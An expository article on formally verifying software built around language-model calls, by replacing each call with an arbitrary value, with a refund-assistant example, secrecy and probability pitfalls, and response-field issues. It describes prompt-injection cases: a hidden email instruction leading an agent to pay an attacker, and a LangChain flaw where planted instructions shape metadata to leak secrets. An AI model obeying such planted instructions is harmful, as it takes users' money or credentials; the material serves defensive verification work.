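# When a language model call can be verified as an arbitrary return value

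## Replacing a model call with an arbitrary value

Formal verification means proving, usually with the help of a checking program, that software meets a stated requirement in every possible run, whereas testing covers only the runs somebody tried. Software built around a language model is hard to verify because its behavior depends partly on text the model writes, which nobody can predict. The usual solution is to leave the model out of the proof and replace its answer with an arbitrary value. If the requirement holds for every possible value, it holds whatever the model writes, even after someone swaps in a newer model. This argument works only if the call can affect whether the requirement is met solely through the value it returns.

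### The scaffold and the call

A language model only produces text. For it to change a file or send a payment, an ordinary program has to send it a request, read the reply, carry out the action specified there, send back the result and repeat. Scaffold here means any such program. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of the design decisions behind one desktop scaffold, uses the word harness, and other writers use framework, orchestrator or containment layer. The scaffold also determines what happens when a reply breaks off halfway, the network drops or the model outputs a request to delete a file.

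A model call is everything that happens from the moment the scaffold sends a request until it resumes, with or without an answer. If the scaffold waits forty seconds, the call includes the model's computation, anything else the provider's servers do in that time, and anything other programs do to the data the scaffold relies on.

To prove something about a program that calls an ordinary function, a verifier uses the function's contract, which states what the function needs and what it guarantees. A sorting function's contract guarantees that the output has the same items as the input, in ascending order. Someone checks the function's code against the contract once, and every later proof can rely on it. Neither step works for a language model. "The answer is a sensible response to the customer" does not translate into a formula. Some narrower guarantees would, but at the size of current models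 nobody has a practical way to check them against the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) states that the output depends on the weights, the prompt and the state of the decoding, and that no analyser that works on program text yields anything useful about it.

A proof that holds for every answer the model could return needs no contract for the call. Verification tools already support this. In Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, a programmer can declare a function without a body. If the declaration carries no guarantee, the guarantee defaults to "true", which implies nothing about the result. Anything then proved about the calling program holds for any result of the declared type.

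### A refund assistant

Suppose that a shop lets a language model handle refund requests. The shop has set aside 1,000 euros for refunds, and no single refund may exceed 100 euros. The scaffold keeps the amount already paid in a variable called spent, which starts at 0, and runs these lines for every ticket, that is, for every customer's message:

```
1  left   := 1000 − spent
2  answer := call_model(ticket, left)
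3  action := parse(answer)
4  if action is Refund(x) and 0 < x ≤ min(100, left):
5      pay(x)
6      spent := spent + x
```

Line 2 is the model call. The parser in line 3 turns the model's text into Refund(x), where x is an amount in euros, or into something else, in which case the scaffold pays nothing. The claim to prove is that the total paid out never exceeds 1,000 euros.

The assistant's state consists of the values of its variables at one moment, such as spent = 930 and left = 70. An external event is an effect outside the scaffold's memory, such as the payment in line 5. A trace is the sequence of states and external events in one run. It might begin with spent = 0, a payment of 60, spent = 60, a payment of 100, spent = 160.

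A property of single traces is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps. The claim about the 1,000 euros is a safety property because any run that breaks it has a first payment that takes the total over the limit, and the trace up to that payment is enough to show the violation. "Every ticket eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, since after any finite wait the answer may still come. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a short essay by a security practitioner, argues that safety properties are the tractable ones in this field. One of its examples is that a scaffold must never pass untrusted input to a tool that can write.

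### Havoc and over-approximation

Havoc is a verifier's instruction that gives a variable an arbitrary value of its type. In *Static Program Verification (ctd.)*, a lecture at Imperial College London, Donaldson illustrates it with a three-line program that sets x to 5, havocs x, then asserts that x equals 5. The assertion may fail, and so may the opposite assertion, that x differs from 5, because havoc discards everything known about x's earlier value. The instruction is used only for analysis and is never executed. To check the assertions without trying values one at a time, the verifier turns the program into a logical formula in which x is an unknown, and a solver searches for a value that makes an assertion false. If the solver proves that no such value exists, the program is correct.

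An arbitrary value is different from a random one, and the *Nondeterminism* chapter of the manual for CProver, a family of tools for checking C programs, warns against confusing the two. A random choice has probabilities, so an argument about it may neglect very improbable outcomes. Havoc assigns no probabilities, so an answer that a model would give once in a billion calls counts as much as its usual one. According to the same chapter, two calls to a function replaced this way can return different results for the same input. This is inconvenient when the function is a mathematical one, but it roughly matches how a language model behaves.

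Replacing a computation with a havoc produces an over-approximation of the original program, which allows everything the original can do and perhaps more. Donaldson's example is a function that computes a number t in one of two ways and afterwards depends only on whether t is positive. He replaces the computation with a havoc of t, and the assertion at the end can still be verified. Since the abstract function has all the behaviours of the real one, the real one must be correct too. However, a failed assertion in the abstract function does not show that the real one is wrong. When he keeps the computation of t and instead replaces the later step that sets x with a havoc of x, the assertion that x is not negative fails in the abstract function, although the real one is correct.

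So when a proof about the refund assistant fails, we still have to check whether the real model could cause the failure. Consider the claim that nobody who only wrote to say thank you gets a refund. If the model's answer is arbitrary, this claim is false however well the real model behaves, because Refund(100) is a possible answer to any ticket. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* makes the practical complaint that if the stand-in for the model may return any string, a checker may report runs that no real model would ever cause, and these are hard to tell from genuine design flaws.

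### A first proof

To prove the claim about the 1,000 euros, we replace line 2 with "havoc answer". We also add a variable, paid, which is not in the scaffold, to track the total of all payments so far. We then show that "paid = spent, and spent ≤ 1000" is true before and after every ticket.

1. Before the first ticket, paid and spent are both 0, so the statement holds.
2. Assume that it holds when a ticket arrives. Line 1 then sets left to 1000 − spent.
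3. The call returns an arbitrary answer. It is still true that left = 1000 − spent and that paid = spent. **(silent assumption)**
4. If the test in line 4 fails, nothing changes, and the statement still holds.
5. If the test succeeds, then x ≤ left = 1000 − spent, so the new total, spent + x, is at most 1000.
6. Lines 5 and 6 add x to paid and to spent, so the statement holds again.

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of tickets. The proof uses no fact about the model. The request contains the value of `left`, but the model may ignore it, so only the test in line 4 keeps the total within the limit. If a programmer trusts the model to respect `left` and shortens the test to `0 < x ≤ 100`, the proof fails at step 5, because with `spent = 950` the answer `Refund(100)` takes the total to 1,050. A verifier reports that run even if the model has never exceeded `left` before.

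Step 3 holds only if spent did not change while the scaffold was waiting and no money went out in the meantime by some other route. The pseudo-code doesn't state this assumption, but line 2 assigns only one variable, and most readers will assume the others stay the same. Lecture slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, define the verifier's instruction havoc(x) as giving x an arbitrary value and leaving all other variables unchanged. Anyone who writes "havoc answer" in place of the call is therefore also claiming that the call doesn't change spent. No verifier will flag this claim, because it is part of what the instruction means.

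Under the textbook rule for function calls, as Donaldson teaches it, the verifier havocs the variable that receives the result and also every variable that the called function may modify. For an ordinary function, one can get the list of those variables from its code, though he has his students work out why this is easy in the lecture's small teaching language and not at all easy in Java or C. A model call has no such code to read, and the things that could change `spent` are elsewhere anyway, such as a second copy of the assistant working on another ticket or an employee entering a refund by hand. Step 3 is true if `spent` is a private variable of a program that handles one ticket at a time, but it is a guess if `spent` is a row in a database that several programs share, and the six lines of pseudo-code look the same in both cases.

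*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives an example of how such a guess goes wrong. A system has a budget of $100,000. One agent can spend $45,000 and another $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. The rules let both spend at the same moment, which puts the system $5,000 over budget. Database researchers call this write skew. One could apply the textbook rule to the refund assistant and havoc `spent` along with the answer. The verifier would then find a run in which `left` is 1,000, `spent` has meanwhile risen to 1,000, and `Refund(100)` passes the test. This can happen with a shared database, but the proof would also fail for a shop whose assistant handles one ticket at a time, where it can't happen.

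### The replacement in current work

Several 2026 works replace the model with something arbitrary. Sterling proves that a budget limit, or any similar rule, holds for arbitrary proposals from the agents, whether they result from a model's mistake or a deliberate attack. Metere treats the model as an adversarial oracle that can act only through a typed interface. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify a small agent framework against a model that may return any action of the declared type.

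Model checkers, which exhaustively search a system's reachable states, can also treat a model call as returning an arbitrary value. *Specifying a multimodal AI orchestrator in TLA+ before implementation* (Mirzenco, 2026) describes a production system that coordinates vision, text, video and search services. Mirzenco's team first specified the system in TLA+, a language for describing systems as sequences of states, and let each AI service return any of a set of defined outcomes, such as success or timeout. The checker explored about 58,000 states for the back end and about 30,000 for the front end. TraceFix, a tool from the Sensing & Reasoning Lab at Rutgers University, checks how several agents coordinate. It represents the agents' decisions as either/or branches, and the checker may take either one. The field is still small. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026),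 a systematic review of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents, found 38 studies published since 2022 that met its criteria.

Depending on the work, the stand-in can return any proposal, any action of a fixed type, or one of a few outcomes. In the refund assistant it could return anything, and the proof still depended on step 3. When does "any output" cover everything the call can do?

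## When the replacement is sound and what it preserves

An abstract call that can return any output covers a real model call if every possible behaviour of the real call is also a possible behaviour of the abstract one. We write both in the same form to compare them.

### The real call and the abstract call

Let s be the state when the scaffold sends the request. The state has to include everything that the scaffold may read later and everything that the property mentions, so `spent` belongs to it even when it is a row in a shared database. From s, the real call emits a sequence of external events, which may be empty, finite or infinite. It then has one of three outcomes:

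- return(v, s′): the scaffold resumes in state s′ with the value v.
- fail(s′): the scaffold resumes in state s′ with an error, such as a dropped connection, and without a value.
- no end: the scaffold never resumes. An infinite sequence of events always has this outcome.

Let R(s) be the set of all pairs of an event sequence and an outcome that are possible from s. There are usually many, because the model samples its text, the network is sometimes slow and other programs run at the same time. Nobody could list R(s) for an actual model. Fortunately the argument needs only a larger set that we can describe:

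```
H(s) = { (no events, return(v, s)) : v ∈ T }
```

The abstract call, "havoc answer", emits nothing, leaves the state unchanged, and can return any value of type T, the declared type of the answer. It covers the real call if R(s) is a subset of H(s) for every state s in which the scaffold can make the call.

No real call passes this test if we apply it literally, because every call changes something, such as the provider's logs and the network statistics on the scaffold's computer. We therefore ignore every variable that the scaffold never reads and the property doesn't mention, and every event that the property doesn't mention. The test then reduces to four conditions. We need a fifth because R(s) is a simplified description that has no clock and no record of who else may be watching.

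1. Type condition: every value that the call returns belongs to T.
2. Frame condition: no variable that the scaffold reads later, or that the property mentions, changes during the call.
3. Event condition: no external event that the property mentions occurs during the call.
4. Outcome condition: the call always returns.
5. Observation condition: whether the property holds doesn't depend on how long the call takes, or on what anybody learns from it by a route missing from the description.

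The type condition is easy to meet if T is "any text". If T is narrower, a program must reject everything outside it, and that program becomes part of the trusted base, the parts of the system that the proof assumes are correct. Moon and Varshney, for example, trust the parser and a small connecting layer to supply only actions of the declared type.

For the frame condition, *A Relational Program Logic with Data Abstraction and Dynamic Framing* (Banerjee, Nagasamudram and colleagues, 2019) lists what someone must establish before leaving a private invariant out of the reasoning about other code. They must identify the memory locations that belong to the module, make sure that the invariant depends only on those locations, show that all other code writes elsewhere, and establish the invariant at the start. In the refund assistant, the locations are `spent` and `paid`, the invariant "paid =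 spent, and spent ≤ 1000" depends on nothing else, and both variables start at 0. The remaining step is to show that all other code, including programs on the provider's servers and anything else with access to the shop's database, writes elsewhere.

The same call may meet the event condition for one property and fail it for another, depending on which events the property mentions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses the policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A scaffold that reads a file and then calls a hosted model violates this policy, because the call sends a request over the network. Replacing the call with "havoc answer" removes the violation from the program under analysis, so a verifier will confirm that the policy holds. The claim about the 1,000 euros mentions only payments, so the request does not affect it.

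A programmer can often meet the outcome condition by making failed calls return values. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, a 2026 work on typed agents, a call to an agent returns a program wrapped in a success marker if the program passes the type check, and a value meaning "nothing" if the call has used up its allowed depth of sub-agents. The calling program and the proof must then handle both kinds of value.

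The observation condition is easy to overlook because standard definitions already omit what it covers. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, call two programs equivalent if equal inputs lead to equal outputs, ignoring timing. A definition can even omit the order of events. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent whose user authorises a payment and later sends "cancel". An attacker who delays the payment until after the cancellation changes neither the list of the user's inputs nor the list of payments, so the attack is visible only in a record that interleaves the two lists.

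### The whole interval of the call

The conditions apply to everything that runs during the call, so a refund that an employee enters by hand breaks the frame condition, as does a second scaffold thread that changes `spent`. The scaffold's own code can also break it if the provider's server can call back into the scaffold before the answer arrives.

Security researchers have long assumed this much about calls to untrusted code. Dongol also analyses programs that run in an enclave, a part of a computer shielded from the rest, and call functions outside it. He assumes that the attacker chooses what those functions return, can change unprotected memory between any two reads, and can re-enter the enclave while an outside function is still running. If we treat the enclave as the scaffold and the outside function as the model call, "havoc answer" covers the attacker's choice of return value but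 not the memory changes or the re-entry.

Comparing the state before the call with the state afterwards isn't enough either. Suppose another thread sets `spent` to 5,000 and restores the old value a second later. When the scaffold resumes, s′ = s, but the claim "spent ≤ 1000 at all times" is false, and a third program may have read the row in the meantime and acted on it. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) gives the frame condition a form that covers this case. Its scoped invariants have to hold in every state in which external code is running, from a given point in a call until just before that call returns, including during any further calls made on the way. They may lapse after the return.

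### The matching theorem

Let X be the set of variables that the scaffold reads or the property mentions. X includes the record of events so far that the property mentions, such as `paid` in the refund proof. A real state and an abstract state match if the scaffold is at the same line in both and they agree on every variable in X. For now, a whole call counts as one step.

**Theorem.** Suppose that whenever a real call takes the scaffold from state s to state s′, and abstract state a matches s, the abstract call can take a to some state a′ that matches s′. Let I be a statement about the variables in X. If I is true at the start of the abstract program, and each of its steps keeps I true, then I is true in every state of every real run.

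The proof takes an arbitrary real run s₀, s₁, s₂, … and builds an abstract run a₀, a₁, a₂, … that matches it state by state.

1. Let a₀ have the same initial values as s₀. The two states match.
2. Assume that sₖ and aₖ match, and that the next step is an ordinary line of the scaffold. The line reads only variables in X, on which the two states agree. The abstract program can therefore take the same step, and the resulting states match.
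3. Assume that sₖ and aₖ match, and that the next step is a model call. By the supposition, the abstract call has a step from aₖ to a state that matches sₖ₊₁. Let that state be aₖ₊₁.
4. By induction, every state of the real run has a matching state in an abstract run. I is true in the abstract state, and the real state agrees with it on every variable that I mentions. So I is true in the real state.

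Step 3 relies on the return value being arbitrary. The model may have chosen its answer by any method, using the whole conversation, its training, a random draw or a plan to defraud the shop. The abstract run only has to contain the same answer, and it can, because the proof of I covers all answers.

Matching runs step by step in this way is called forward simulation. The real call takes billions of machine steps and the abstract one takes a single step, so the property must keep the same truth value when we add steps in which nothing visible happens. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, call this stuttering insensitivity, and every formula of TLA, the logic behind TLA+, has it. In their example, a clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds also counts as a clock that shows hours and minutes, although the minutes stay the same for sixty steps at a time.

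The theorem as stated covers the states between steps. It extends to states during a call if the frame and event conditions hold throughout the call, because the variables in X then keep the values they had when the scaffold sent the request, and I was true of those values.

### The widened call

When one of the conditions fails, the general repair is to widen the abstract call so that it allows more behaviors. A widened call has three parameters: a write set W of variables that may change, a set E₀ of external events that may occur, and a set O of possible outcomes.

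```
repeat any number of times:
    havoc every variable in W
    emit one event from E₀, or none
choose an outcome from O
if the outcome is "return":  havoc answer
```

If O contains "no end", the loop may also run forever. "Havoc answer" is the special case in which W and E₀ are empty and O contains only "return". To model delay, we add a clock to the state, put it in W, and let the call move it only forwards. We must also represent an outside reader, either with a variable that holds what the reader has seen or with an event for each reading.

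The theorem still holds if we add a variable to W, an event to E₀ or an outcome to O. Step 3 requires only that the abstract call has some matching step, and these additions give the call more steps without removing any, so any existing match remains. A write set that is too large can therefore never make a false invariant provable, though it can make a true one unprovable.

How much precision a widening costs depends on the property, as the claim about the 1,000 euros shows.

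- If O also contains "fail" and the scaffold skips a ticket whose call has failed, the proof gains one trivial case.
- If E₀ contains web searches, the proof stays as it was, because the claim mentions only payments.
- If E₀ contains payments, the proof fails at the first ticket. The loop can emit eleven payments of 100 euros before line 4 has tested anything.
- If W contains `spent`, the proof fails even when the scaffold reads `spent` again after the call. By then the variable may hold 0 although the shop has paid out 1,000 euros, and the test in line 4 lets the next refund through.

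The proof fails with `spent` in W because it allows other programs to write any number to the row, which is too pessimistic for most shops. A verifier can account for this if we restrict how the variables in W may change. In the refund assistant, the restriction could be that every change by another program keeps "paid = spent, and spent ≤ 1000" true. If the scaffold then computes `left` after the call, and no other program changes the row until line 6 is complete, the proof succeeds. The proof now assumes that the other programs obey the restriction, and someone has to check this for each of them.

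Drossopoulou and colleagues show that one can sometimes get such a restriction without seeing the other code. In their main example, an online shop calls an unknown buyer object to request payment and passes it the shop's account. The buyer's code might pay, do nothing or try to empty the account. But withdrawing money requires a key as well as the account. If the buyer has no access to the key before the call, and the shop's own code never leaks it, the balance can't fall during the call. It may still rise, so the write set contains the balance, with the restriction that it never drops below its old value. The argument relies on a programming language in which code can't forge a reference to the key. For a model call, the corresponding questions are which credentials are on the provider's servers and which ones the scaffold put into the prompt.

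For a published proof, the best choice is probably the widest call for which the proof still holds, because the reader then doesn't have to take the variables in W or the events in E₀ on trust.

### Which properties survive

Clarkson and Schneider model a system as the set of all its traces, and a property of single traces as the set of traces it permits. The system satisfies the property if all its traces are in that set. When the five conditions hold, every real trace matches an abstract trace in every respect that matters to the scaffold or the property. So if all abstract traces satisfy the property, the real ones do too. This holds for "the total never exceeds 1,000 euros" and also for "every ticket eventually gets an answer", which is not a safety property.

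Safety properties are preserved even if a call can hang forever, without events or changes, and "no end" is not in O. The real run then stops at a point that the abstract run also reaches, so any safety violation would show in the finite part before that point, where the two runs match. We can't ignore calls that fail, because after a failure the scaffold resumes and runs an error handler that the abstract program never enters. We also can't ignore hangs for a liveness property such as "every ticket eventually gets an answer", which fails as soon as one call hangs.

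Some definitions consider only runs that finish, so they can miss violations in software meant to run indefinitely. Dongol points out that his main integrity property is vacuously true of a service that answers requests forever, because the service never completes a run, and he adds a version for infinite runs.

Other requirements compare runs with each other. For example, no single run can violate "Two customers who send the same message get the same refund." Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty, which classifies whole sets of traces as acceptable or not. Replacing the real model with an arbitrary value adds traces, and going back to the real model removes them, so a proof is sure to carry over only if the hyperproperty stays true whenever traces are removed. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed and show that this kind of reasoning is valid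 for exactly these.

The requirement about the two customers is subset-closed, because if no pair of runs violates it, removing runs can't create a pair that does. The same holds for observational determinism, a definition of secrecy in which any two runs that start out looking alike to an outsider must continue to look alike. Lamport and Schneider state the criterion in terms of a requirement's form. If a requirement begins with "for all runs b₁, for all runs b₂", contains no "there is a run", and holds with the arbitrary value, it also holds with the real model. If it does contain "there is a run", they can guarantee this only if the two systems are equivalent. For a model call, equivalence would mean that the real model can return every value of the type in every situation, and an arbitrary value is useful because nobody has to show anything like that.

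The replacement doesn't preserve limits on averages either. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring the mean response time over all runs to be under one second. A system with one run of 0.5 seconds and one of 1.3 seconds meets this limit, with a mean of 0.9 seconds. Without the quicker run, the mean is 1.3 seconds. The replacement would preserve a limit on the response time of every run.

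A property that requires another run to exist can still be subset-closed if that run belongs to a different system. Dongol's relative integrity compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions hidden in emails or documents. Suppose a user tells the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice names Mallory as the payee, the reference agent also pays Mallory, so the payment satisfies the property. If a hidden instruction makes the agent pay Mallory another £1,000, this violates the property, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. The definition requires a run of the reference agent to exist, so removing runs from the real agent can't make the property false, and Dongol proves that it is subset-closed.

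This also means that the replacement is safe on only one side of the comparison. If we replaced the model with an arbitrary value in the reference agent too, the reference would gain runs that it doesn't really have. These could include a run with two payments, in which case the comparison would accept the attack.

### A secret in the prompt

The most important casualties are definitions of secrecy that refer to the set of possible outputs. Suppose that the shop has a secret discount code h with four digits, and that its assistant answers customers in public:

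```
1  request := ticket + "Internal discount code: " + h
2  answer  := call_model(request)
3  publish(answer)
```

One natural definition of secrecy, called possibilistic, requires that the set of things an outsider could see be the same for every value of the secret. Here, that means the program can publish the same set of texts whether h is 4711 or 0815.

Replacing line 2 with "havoc answer" gives an abstract program that can publish any text, whether h is 4711 or 0815. The set of possible outputs is the same for both values, so the abstract program satisfies the definition.

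Now suppose the real model copies the code into its answer. If h is 4711, the program publishes 4711, and if h is 0815, it publishes 0815. The sets of possible outputs differ, and every customer can read the code. Yet all five conditions hold: the answer is a text, no variable changes during the call, the program publishes only after the call, the call returns, and no timing or hidden reader is involved. The theorem is still correct, and every invariant proved of the abstract program is true of the real one, but secrecy in this sense is not an invariant. The abstract program satisfied the definition only because it also had runs that published 0815 when h was 4711, and the real program has no such runs.

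This problem is decades older than language models. Clarkson and Schneider compare a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit with one that always outputs the secret bit. Every behaviour of the second is also a behaviour of the first, but only the first keeps the secret under a possibilistic definition. Morgan (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, shows that under the usual rules for developing a program step by step, "choose v from T" may become "set v to h", where h is the secret. This is known as the refinement paradox. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still describes it as an old and difficult problem, and extends Morgan's solution to models of organisations that include people.

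Whether a secrecy property survives refinement depends on its definition, and the same name can cover several definitions. Kammüller writes that noninterference, the classical term for the absence of flows from secret to public data, does not in general survive refinement. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) gives noninterference as an example of a subset-closed property, which does survive. *Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) uses the possibilistic version as its example of a property that can be lost. One therefore has to check whether the formula requires another run to exist.

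The replacement preserves observational determinism, but with "havoc answer" the definition is too strict to be useful. To check it, a verifier typically runs two copies of the program and compares what they publish. Each copy gets its own arbitrary answer, so the published texts can differ even if we delete the discount code from line 1. The verifier then rejects a program that leaks nothing.

To repair this, we fix the model before comparing the runs. Let ω be an arbitrary function from requests to answers. Sterling uses the same device for a different purpose, turning runs with unpredictable steps into predictable ones that receive their information from an oracle ω. The secrecy claim becomes: for every ω, and for any two codes h and h′, the program publishes the same text. In the two-copy check, this amounts to one added line:

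```
assume: if request = request′ then answer = answer′
```

If the prompt includes the code, the two requests differ, so the assumption does not apply and the proof fails, as it should. If it doesn't, the requests are equal, so the answers are equal and the proof succeeds. If the program makes several calls, ω has to depend on all requests so far.

The repair also covers random sampling if ω stands for the model together with its random draws. For each possible set of draws, the published text is the same under both codes. If the draws don't depend on the code, each text also has the same probability under both. This is probabilistic noninterference, which Clarkson and Schneider define and which is stronger than the possibilistic version. The result assumes that the model can't get the code in any other way, such as from a provider's memory of earlier conversations.

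Morgan's own solution changes the rules of refinement. Alongside the program's variables, he keeps a set H of the values the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. A development step may enlarge H but never shrink it. "Choose v from T" leaves H unchanged, while "set v to h" reduces it to a single value, so a step can no longer replace the first with the second. He also shows that the observer must be assumed to remember everything, so a program that sets v to h and then immediately to 0 has still revealed h. The same applies to an assistant that posts an answer and deletes it a moment later. The drawback for model calls is that somebody would have to show that the real model's answer doesn't shrink H. If the secret is in the prompt, that means proving something about the model's weights, which the method was meant to avoid.

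### What happens to probabilities

Possibilistic secrecy can also fail to protect the code when the real model removes no runs, because it doesn't depend on how likely each output is. Many models sample each word from a distribution that gives every word a positive probability, however tiny. With such a model, the shop's program could publish any text regardless of the code, so the two sets of possible texts are equal for the real program too, even though it prints the correct code nearly every time. Lecture notes at the University of Oregon describe the same effect with a random number generator. The generator could have produced any number the program outputs, but the secret number comes up more often, so an adversary who runs the program many times can work it out.

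Clarkson and Schneider mention that when the exact probabilities in a system are unknown, one can represent them by a choice without probabilities. Havoc does this, so it discards information about how likely each return value is. Suppose the shop asks three model-based reviewers to approve every large refund, and pays only if all three agree. In tests, each of them wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent requests. If their errors were independent, a fraudulent request would get past all three once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001), but the individual error rates don't establish independence.

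The multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent. If the same forged receipts fool all three reviewers, 1% of fraudulent requests get past them, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. From the 1% figures alone, we know only that the true rate is between 0 and 1%. Dependence can be even more harmful if the shop pays when at least two of the three approve. Independent reviewers would let through about 0.03% of fraudulent requests. If the errors always come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs failing on 0.5% of requests, every reviewer is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the shop pays 1.5% of fraudulent requests, more than the 1% it would pay with a single reviewer.

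Havoc doesn't establish the 1% or the independence. The abstract program has a run in which all three reviewers are wrong, but it doesn't specify how rare that run is. Using a separate "havoc" instruction for each reviewer allows every combination of answers, but it doesn't make the answers statistically independent.

Lamport and Schneider note that hyperproperties about the probability of an outcome need a probability measure on the system's runs, which somebody has to provide. Metere mentions probabilistic model checkers as a way to get from worst-case to expected-case guarantees, under specific assumptions about how the model samples its output, but doesn't pursue the idea. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) analyses the recorded histories of agents that share data, and it also leaves out the sampling distribution of the individual calls. Its theorems hold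 for whatever history the agents produced. However, a detected conflict doesn't prove that the agent would have answered differently if it had read other data, since that is a claim about runs that never took place.

A proof that treats the reviewers' answers as arbitrary can still support a probabilistic argument. It can show that, whatever the reviewers answer, the scaffold pays a large refund only if all three have approved it. The probability of paying a fraudulent request is then at most the probability that all three approve it. Multiplying the reviewers' error rates is justified if each rate stays at or below 1% even among the requests that the earlier reviewers got wrong. The shop can estimate how often all three fail together by giving them the same fraudulent requests.

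## What the returned value can be

In the refund assistant, T, the type of every answer, was "any text", and line 3 turned that text into an action. A real reply changes form at least twice before the scaffold tests it. First, the provider's client library turns the bytes from the network into a response object with named fields. Then a parser turns some of those fields into an action. A verifier can put the arbitrary value before, between or after these conversions.

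### Bytes, objects and actions

If T is "any sequence of bytes", the proof covers anything that can arrive over the connection, including half a message. It must then also cover the client library and the parser, which is a lot of code to verify to prove a rule about refunds. Choosing a more structured type for T shortens the proof because more of that code is trusted instead of verified.

| Arbitrary value | Code the proof covers | Code the proof takes on trust |
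|---|---|---|
| bytes | client library, parser, scaffold | network software, language runtime |
| response object | parser, scaffold | the above and the client library |
| typed action | scaffold | the above and the parser |

The proof does not require the parser to pick the right action. If the parser reads "No refund for this customer" as Refund(100), the proof still holds, because it already covers Refund(100) as an answer to any ticket. The same is true of the parser that Moon and Varshney trust. The parser must still finish, though, and it must not change anything the property mentions. Some Python programs parse a reply by running it as code, since Refund(100) is valid Python. Such a parser can do anything before it returns a well-typed action, including changing what the property mentions.

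Even a simple type can mean different things in the proof and in the program. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. None of the translations accounted for how the two languages treat large integers. Python's integers can grow without limit, but in C a sum that exceeds its type has undefined behavior, and on many machines it wraps round to a negative number. Verifiers such as Dafny, like Python, use unlimited integers by default. Suppose the shop drops its limit per refund, and a C programmer writes the test as `0 < x and spent + x ≤ 1000`. With spent = 930 and x = 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer, the sum can wrap round to −2,147,482,719 and pass. A proof that uses unlimited integers does not cover this case. The original line 4 avoids the problem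 by comparing x with `left`.

Could the provider guarantee the type instead? Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this works. The programmer sends a schema that lists the fields of the answer and their types. Anthropic's servers compile it into a grammar, which restricts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can produce next. The result is valid in most cases, but the page lists exceptions that matter to a proof:

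- The servers don't enforce numerical limits. If the schema requires an amount of at most 100, Anthropic's client library removes the limit, mentions it in the field's description, and checks the reply afterwards if the programmer uses a function that validates replies.
- A refusal takes precedence over the schema, and an answer that reaches the token limit may stop halfway. Both arrive with the status code for success.
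- The capitalization of a value from a fixed list may differ from the schema, without any error.

The last exception looks harmless. But suppose the model must choose between "Pay refund" and "Escalate to human", and the scaffold continues like this:

```
if decision = "Escalate to human":  notify(employee)
else:                               pay(x)
```

A verifier that assumes `decision` is one of the two values will confirm that the scaffold pays only when the model has chosen "Pay refund". But if the real reply is "Escalate to Human", with a capital letter the scaffold doesn't expect, the customer gets the money. The fix is for the verifier to let `decision` be any text, and for the scaffold to compare it with both values, ignoring capitals, and do nothing if neither matches. A schema on the provider's side makes bad replies rarer, but the scaffold's own test ensures that the type condition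 is met.

A narrow type also helps little if one of its values is a program. Moon and Varshney point out that an interface offering a general command line guarantees only that the model stays within what that command line allows.

### The fields around the text

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows a typical reply with an identifier, a list of content blocks, a stop reason and counts of the tokens the model read and wrote. OpenAI's equivalent object has 39 fields. A proof that treats only the text as arbitrary assumes that the scaffold ignores the other fields or that they hold their usual values. But scaffolds read several of these fields, and the model can influence some of them.

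- The stop reason tells the scaffold why the reply ended. Anthropic lists seven, and the model can bring several of them about, for instance by requesting a tool or by writing until it reaches the limit. The list can grow, so a proof by cases needs one more case for a value that doesn't exist yet.
- A tool request contains the tool's name, its input and an identifier, which the scaffold repeats when it sends back the result. Suppose the scaffold also files an employee's approval under that identifier. If identifiers are arbitrary, a second request can reuse the identifier of an approved one and run without approval. Either we trust the provider to keep identifiers unique, or the scaffold numbers the requests itself.
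- Usage counts rise with the length of the answer. If the scaffold subtracts them from a budget, the proof that the budget never grows needs the assumption that no count is negative.
- A citation points to a passage in a document and may quote it, so whoever wrote the document has chosen part of the returned value.

The client library may also combine fields. The Ruby library for OpenAI's models has a property that joins all the text items of a reply into one string. If a scaffold checks each item separately and then parses the combined string, "Refund(5" and "000)" can both pass a filter that would block "Refund(5000)".

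A flaw disclosed in December 2025 in LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, shows that security can depend on a neglected field. LangChain can convert its objects into a storable form and later rebuild them, recognizing them by a reserved marker. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), the storing functions didn't escape ordinary data that contained the same marker, so the loading functions rebuilt that data as if it were a LangChain object. According to the advisory, the most common route is through two fields that accompany the model's text, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`. An attacker can influence these fields by planting instructions in something the model reads. Some of LangChain's streaming functions store and reload the fields internally, so a programmer could be exposed without calling the storing or loading functions directly.

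Under the old default settings, an attacker could obtain secrets from environment variables, where many applications keep passwords and access keys. They could also create objects from an approved list of classes, some of which have side effects such as network requests. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, writes that it went unnoticed for two and a half years, partly because a step was missing from the storing functions and auditors tend to look at the loading ones. Cyata sells protection for agents and so has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but the advisory agrees with it on the mechanism. Neither reports an actual attack. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as those before 0.3.81 and those from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 1.2.5.

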